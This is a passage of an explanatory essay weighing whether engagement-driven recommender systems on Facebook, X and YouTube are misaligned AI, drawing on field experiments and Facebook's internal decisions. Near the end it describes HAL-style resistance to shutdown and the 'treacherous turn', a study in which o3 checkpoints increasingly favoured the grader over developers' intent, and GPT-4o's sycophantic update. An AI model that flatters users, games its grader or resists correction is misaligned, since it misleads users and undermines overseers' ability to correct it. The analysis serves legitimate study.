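Freitas-Groff, an economist, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes but doubts that current ones do. He argues that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it should be swamped by noise and by the gains from showing people what they already like.

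The ten-step example favors Russell's argument on this point because it assumes that three videos can raise the probability of a click from 0.2 to 0.9. If they raised it only to 0.55, shifting the user would increase total clicks only after more than 21 steps, and the system would have to detect a gain of 0.05 clicks per step among all the other reasons people click or don't.

Freitas-Groff also distinguishes preferences from information. Someone may start watching a YouTube channel every day because they have just learned it exists, even though what they want hasn't changed.

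A commenter on the post, reallyeli, offered the simpler explanation that the recommender shows extreme content because people click on it, and that any radicalization is a side effect. reallyeli suggested asking whether training would select the same recommender if extreme content did not make people more predictable, and guessed that it would.

The two explanations imply different behavior. A recommender that exploits the incentive will sometimes show a user an item with a lower chance of a click than the alternatives, as with the 0.2 in the example, because the item makes later clicks more likely. A recommender that merely follows demand should do this only when it is testing. An operator could look for this pattern in its own records, but outsiders can't see the click predictions they would need.

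Another commenter, Flodorner, replied to Freitas-Groff that Facebook already used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which estimates the long-run value of sending or dropping each notification. At first it did no better than the system it was tested against, but it did better as it retrained every day on data it had generated. Flodorner thought this gave the system at least a theoretical incentive to change users, depending on what information it had about them, but pointed out that the published experiments did not show whether a myopic method would have done as well.

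*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that Facebook's previous notification system could not capture value that arrives long after the decision to send a notification. So Facebook was optimizing over a long horizon with the new system, which answers one part of Freitas-Groff's doubt. But the new system decided when to notify people, and the benefit may have come from not annoying them so much that they ignored later notifications, which is very different from changing their politics.

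Reinforcement learning, the training method that Russell's argument requires, has become more common since he made the argument. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports that recommender, search and advertising systems increasingly use it to fit large generative models to user behaviour and business objectives. The argument also depends on whether people's real preferences shift enough for the training to reward changing them.

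### Rewarded outrage

Fisher relies on a study in which the reward comes from other users. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used software to detect outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Those who received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again, Yale Alumni Magazine reports. The researchers found the same thing in controlled experiments on a simulated Twitter, which strengthens the case that the likes were the cause. People in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, responded less to this feedback. Those who became more outraged over time were mostly political moderates, according to Popular Science's *Social media really is making us more morally outraged*.

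This is good evidence that social media changes how people behave, but it measures what they post, and someone can learn that outrage is popular without becoming angrier or wanting to read more of it. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the recommender. Ranking may reinforce what people learn by showing an outraged post to more people and so getting it more likes, but they would also learn that outrage is popular from a chronological feed with a like button.

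### Switching the algorithm off, and on

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of ranking itself, an experiment that gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 election. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes.

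Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) show in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* why the algorithm may have been affecting attitudes after all. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

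Switching off the algorithmic feed had no detectable political effect, as on Facebook, but switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction and raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

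The researchers traced part of the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. X's algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow these activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched it on. People who had used the algorithm for years had presumably already followed such accounts, so the accounts' posts remained in their feeds after they turned it off.

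The ten-step example works the same way. If an experimenter replaces the recommender with a neutral one after the user has acquired a taste for extreme videos, the user still clicks on them with probability 0.9. The experiment finds no effect, even though the recommender caused the whole change.

The asymmetry could also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed, which was not the default, differed from other participants in ways the researchers could not measure, including how easy they were to persuade. Only about 1,200 participants began on that feed, so the positive result comes from a much smaller group than the null result.

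Gauthier and colleagues provide the best evidence here that a deployed recommender changes people's views, and changes in whom people follow come fairly close to changes in what they want to see. But their results fit Russell's explanation poorly. A system that made users more predictable by making them more extreme should push people on the left further left and people on the right further right. X's algorithm moved views in one direction, mainly among Republicans and independents, and did not detectably change partisanship or hostility between the parties. The posts users saw may simply have persuaded them.

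### Changing the mix of posts

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) did find an effect on hostility between the parties. The researchers recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign and used a browser extension to reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. The participants used X normally for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

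Users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these one-week changes to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Still, two degrees is a small shift, the true figure for the first group could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06, and the study did not follow people long enough to show whether the shift lasted. Users who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

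The experiment shows that the posts a recommender selects can change how people feel about their political opponents. It gives less support to the claim that this change increases engagement on X. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, and reordering the feed had no significant effect on time spent or on rates of liking and reposting. An algorithm that maximized engagement might therefore promote hostile posts only because it promoted political posts in general.

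Fisher's most detailed story of radicalization is about YouTube, but the largest experiments on it have found very little polarization. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 participants on a site that looked like YouTube. In three of them, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Some people got two recommendations that agreed with the last video and two that disagreed, while others got three that agreed and one that disagreed.

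The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos among those liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it among those conservatives chose by 12 points. People's opinions hardly changed. The only statistically significant effects were 0.03 and 0.05 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, both in the same experiment. A fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of increasingly extreme videos, and this didn't substantially change their attitudes either.

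The viewing sessions averaged 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues point out that this is far longer than the exposure in most persuasion experiments, many of which do find effects. But a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points over five videos is less than one video per person. The choice of opening video was a bigger change, and it did affect the opinions of moderates. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that slightly more partisan recommendations quickly radicalize the average viewer. They provide little evidence about someone like Matheus Dominguez, who followed recommendations for months, or about the small minority who may be unusually susceptible.

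They also can't show what YouTube's recommender did before 2019, when the company changed it in response to criticism. Fisher's account of Brazil concerns that earlier system. Liu and colleagues collected recommendations after the change and found that extreme videos led, on average, to slightly more moderate ones.

### What the experiments leave unmeasured

These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the studies tested different treatments and measured different outcomes. People spent half an hour on an imitation of YouTube in one study, three months without Facebook's ranking in another, and seven weeks with X's in a third. The platforms also differ in what they promote. Opinions about current events seem to move more easily than party loyalties, a contrast that the University of St.Gallen draws in its summary of the X study, and neither is quite the same as what someone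 wants to watch.

The experiments on X, like those on Facebook, also left everyone else's feed unchanged, so a user whose feed became calmer could still get likes for outraged posts. If recommenders change people mainly by changing what everyone around them says, both the treated and the untreated users have already been affected, and comparing them will miss most of the effect.

Russell's argument depends on recommenders making people more predictable, but none of the experiments measured whether they do. Freitas-Groff proposed letting one group use a recommender while another does not, then putting both groups in the same environment to see whose choices are easier to predict. He expected no effect, and thought a null result would be interesting only if it came from one of the real algorithms, with as much data as the platforms have.

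## How closely do recommender systems resemble misaligned AI?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses recommenders as an early example of a machine pursuing a fixed objective that leaves out most of what people care about. His broader argument does not depend on recommenders having made anyone more predictable. A weak machine with such an objective does little harm, but the harm grows with the machine's ability because it finds more ways to raise its score, including ways its designers never thought to forbid. Russell proposes building machines that start out uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it.

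That uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a system estimates that a proposed change to the feed has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to users and a 40% chance of being worth −1. If it makes the change, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it first lets someone who knows the answer veto the change, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. A system that was certain of its objective would calculate no benefit from the veto. The calculation also assumes that whoever holds the veto wants what users want.

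### What other writers take from the case

The historian Yuval Noah Harari discusses social media at length in *Nexus* (2024), his history of information, because the engagement debacle "exemplifies a much bigger problem afflicting computers," the alignment problem (quoted in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a reader's notes on the book). A computer told to raise YouTube's traffic to a billion hours a day will use methods its owners did not anticipate. The more powerful the computer, the more carefully its owners need to define its goal.

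But Harari also finds an alignment problem in Napoleon, whose victories helped create a unified Germany that later defeated France. If generals can have an alignment problem, the engagement story may show only that powerful organizations choose bad targets. Harari answers that computers choose the means for themselves. Facebook's executives told their software to maximize engagement, and the software found that outrage increased it. Harari compares this to soldiers, who follow orders but still make their own decisions.

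Harari's evidence in *Nexus* overlaps with Fisher's. The endnotes in the Serbian edition (*Neksus*, published by Laguna) cite *The Chaos Machine* once in the chapter on how computers differ from the printing press and five times in the chapter that discusses the alignment problem. Harari also draws on other sources, including Amnesty International's research on Myanmar, but where *Nexus* repeats Fisher's reporting, it does not independently confirm it.

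Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* treats work on recommenders as practice for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do). They expect AGI to raise some of the same technical problems, such as learning values from ordinary language and withstanding manipulation. Intelligence agencies and marketers already attack recommenders with more resources than any company's internal testers have. Billions of people use these systems, so researchers would find out quickly which ideas work. Vendrov and Nixon guess that aligning recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of the AGI alignment problem, though Vendrov has very low confidence that such numbers mean anything.

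This argument depends much more on technical similarity than on past harm. In 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative," but saying that their main argument did not depend much on it.

*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) proposes using alignment research to improve recommenders now. According to the paper, when a company's staff notice a problem such as clickbait, they usually train software to recognize it from examples that people have labelled, then adjust the ranking. This deals with one problem at a time, often after it has become widespread, and favours the problems that designers happen to see.

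They would rather involve the people affected. One food-donation service asked its drivers, donors, recipients and staff to help build models of their own priorities, and the models then voted on how to match donations to recipients. The results were more equitable, and participants thought the process was fairer. A social media company could also show users a summary of what they watched in the past month and ask whether it matched their goals.

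### Whose goal failed?

Calling a recommender misaligned raises the question of whose goals it failed to serve. Fisher reports that Facebook's researchers found that removing a boost for serial reshares, posts that pass along a chain of users, could reduce misinformation by up to 38%. In his account, Mark Zuckerberg refused to make the change because engagement would fall.

The original reporting supports most of this but describes a more conditional refusal. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a component called "downstream MSI", after the "meaningful social interactions" that Facebook began to promote in 2018. This component raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people further along the chain of shares would comment on or share it. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health information. Anna Stepanov,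 who led the team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other content. She wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

On this evidence, the recommender was fairly well aligned with its operator and badly aligned with its users. Russell's proposed machine, which is uncertain about what people want, would not have solved that problem if it had deferred to Facebook, because Zuckerberg held the veto and used it to protect engagement.

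One reply is that the operator, Facebook, was itself following a bad proxy. Its internal points system counted a significant comment as 30 likes. A post by the online publisher BuzzFeed, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying," drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before any adjustment for how well the people knew one another. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the ranking did not reward meaningful interactions.

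Facebook's surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. An employee warned in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. A company that makes its product worse to protect a score may be damaging its business.

That reply explains part of the episode, but the score had some use to Facebook. The 2018 change reduced time spent on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but it also slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily visitors. Facebook also knew about the side effects from its researchers' warnings. If the company had simply mistaken the score for what it wanted, those warnings should have led it to correct the mistake. Facebook announced wider tests of putting less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts only in August 2021, after criticism over the attack on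 the Capitol.

But engagement does not explain every decision. Time magazine reports that in April 2020 Facebook staff proposed demoting pages that built large audiences by copying posts that had already gone viral. These pages accounted for 64% of the views of misinformation from pages but 19% of page views overall. Staff expected no fall in daily logins or likes, but after feedback from Zuckerberg they shelved the plan in favour of projects with a "clearer integrity impact." Zuckerberg approved several other proposals at the same meeting. A spokesperson said that researchers had continued the work and that early results showed no significant effect.

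Vendrov and Nixon expect technology companies to invest heavily in aligned recommenders once someone shows that these are practical and profitable. In this episode, Facebook already had a practical way to reduce misinformation, and the obstacle was that using it might reduce engagement. Technical research could weaken that obstacle by limiting the loss of engagement, and so could anything that made the harm more expensive to the company.

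In February 2026, Zuckerberg testified in a Los Angeles trial over claims that Meta and Google had deliberately built addictive features into their platforms. He denied that Instagram had done so. Fisher discussed the case in the *Offline with Jon Favreau* episode "Zuckerberg Takes the Stand, Pete Hegseth vs. AI, and Max-Maxxing" (2026). He thought its strength was its approach to liability, which required showing that the company's decisions had materially harmed a particular person. This approach treats the company as responsible for what its software did, which makes it a better fit for an operator that got the results it asked for than for one that lost control of its machine.

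### How much did the algorithm do?

Political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips explain YouTube's far-right audience through supply and demand in *Right-Wing YouTube* (2022). Cheap cameras and free distribution let people without a studio or publisher make political videos and find fans. Many viewers already wanted political opinions that television did not offer. A recommender could help them find videos they liked without converting anyone. Munger and Phillips found that viewing of far-right videos peaked in 2017, before YouTube changed its recommender in 2019. This counts against the idea that YouTube was producing ever more extremists through its recommender, though the recommender may still have helped build the 2017 audience.

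Audience demand influenced Fisher's own career. He told Jon Favreau that a week's work on an article might bring 50,000 views, while a day's work on a video could bring 3 million. He had misgivings about YouTube, but began a series there in 2026 because he was tired of trying to persuade people to read news in a form they no longer wanted.

But ranking affects both supply and demand. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." Spanish political parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents harshly but ultimately used what worked. An observer would see politicians supplying attacks and voters responding to them, and might not notice that Facebook had made attacks the easiest way to reach voters.

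Payments can have the same effect. Harari recounts that Facebook introduced a programme in Myanmar in 2016 that paid news channels according to their clicks and views. Legitimate media ran six of the country's top ten Facebook websites in 2015, two in 2017 and none in 2018. Facebook employees decided to pay for clicks and publishers of fake news responded, so the strategy did not come from the software's own optimization.

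The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan stresses how algorithms, platform design and users' behaviour interact. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), he distinguishes platforms where posts go to an author's subscribers, those where posts spread through a network as people reshare them, and those where an algorithm can show them to anyone likely to engage. Facebook combined all three. In a chain of reshares, users decided what to pass on, the share button let them do it with one click, and the downstream boost favoured posts that seemed likely to be reshared further. Removing any one of these factors would have shortened the chain, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the harm the algorithm caused.

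Facebook played down the algorithm's role in a memo that anticipated critical press coverage. It pointed out that American polarization began to rise decades before social media, and that polarization had fallen in several countries where social media was popular. These facts make it unlikely that Facebook is the chief cause of polarization in general, but they are little evidence about whether its ranking made particular conflicts worse.

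### Does a recommender resist correction?

HAL 9000 kills to avoid disconnection, whereas Facebook's engineers could change their recommender whenever the company let them. An internal plan, the *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, proposed testing three changes for one month to find out which worked best in a crisis: limiting the speed of reshares, limiting their depth, and removing the downstream boost. The test would cover most of the countries that Facebook considered most at risk, excluding the United States. Three groups, together making up 3% of users, would each get one change, and another 1% would serve as a comparison.

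The AI systems that most worry alignment researchers would understand that people might correct them and would act to prevent it. In one version, the "treacherous turn", a system behaves well until it is strong enough to do otherwise. A recommender that predicts clicks and comments needs no model of its engineers or their plans. At Facebook, the resistance to correction came from the people who had to approve the changes. Some effects of a recommender outlast it, as when people on X kept following accounts that its algorithm had shown them, but this happens because users have changed, without the software acting to preserve its influence.

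Newer AI models are closer than recommender systems to the alignment researchers' concern. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more.

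A conventional recommender cannot choose between its score and its developers' intent, because it has no separate representation of that intent. A model that can distinguish the two and still favours the grader has a different problem, which better data about human values would not fix by itself. Pleasing a grader is different from resisting correction, since developers might redirect such a model by changing the grader. The experiment supports the narrower worry that training can teach a model to favour whoever scores its work over the people it is supposed to help.

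Practising alignment on recommenders could therefore mislead researchers and the public. Vendrov and Nixon themselves warn that people who came to trust well-aligned recommenders might hand more decisions to AI, even if the methods used to align them stopped working on more capable systems.

### From feeds to chatbots

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing too readily. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought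 the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than a click is, because the user is deliberately judging the answer. It still failed as a proxy, because people can approve of a flattering answer without being better off for it. The case is a cleaner example of misalignment than Facebook's reshare boost, since OpenAI had not wanted a sycophantic model and removed it quickly once the problem became obvious. OpenAI acted quickly partly because the problem was easy to see. Users could quote absurd compliments from their own conversations, while no single Facebook user could see how its ranking had changed politics in Poland.

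OpenAI's incentives may become more like Facebook's. Offline with Jon Favreau also covered the company's decision to put advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT. Zoe Hitzig, a researcher who quit OpenAI, criticized the plan in the New York Times as a repeat of Facebook's mistakes. If revenue depended on how long people talked to ChatGPT, OpenAI might be slower to withdraw a model that kept them talking.

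Whether greater capability helps or hurts depends on what the system uses it for. In the earlier example, engagement is Q + A but a post's value to the user is Q − A/2. Suppose an operator shows only the top eighth of posts, ranked by predicted engagement. If the predictions explain half of the variation in engagement, the average value of those posts to the user is −0.52. With perfect predictions, it falls to −0.74. This is a small example of Russell's claim, since the better predictor does more harm with the same objective.

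If the operator instead ranks by an estimate of value from the noisy survey described earlier, whose errors had a variance of 8, the top eighth are worth 1.04 on average. If a more capable model reduces that variance to 2, the average rises to 1.65.

Language models make the second kind of improvement more practical. They can recognize the values that a post expresses, as they did in the experiments on X, and they can ask people what they want. Vendrov and Nixon imagine a recommender that lets a user describe a long-term goal, such as getting fit or seeing more of their friends, and adjusts its suggestions to help. But the same abilities would let an operator find more precisely what keeps each person online. Vendrov and Nixon also warn that even a well-meaning operator could filter out too much anger, suppressing justified outrage at a genocide along with the quarrels.
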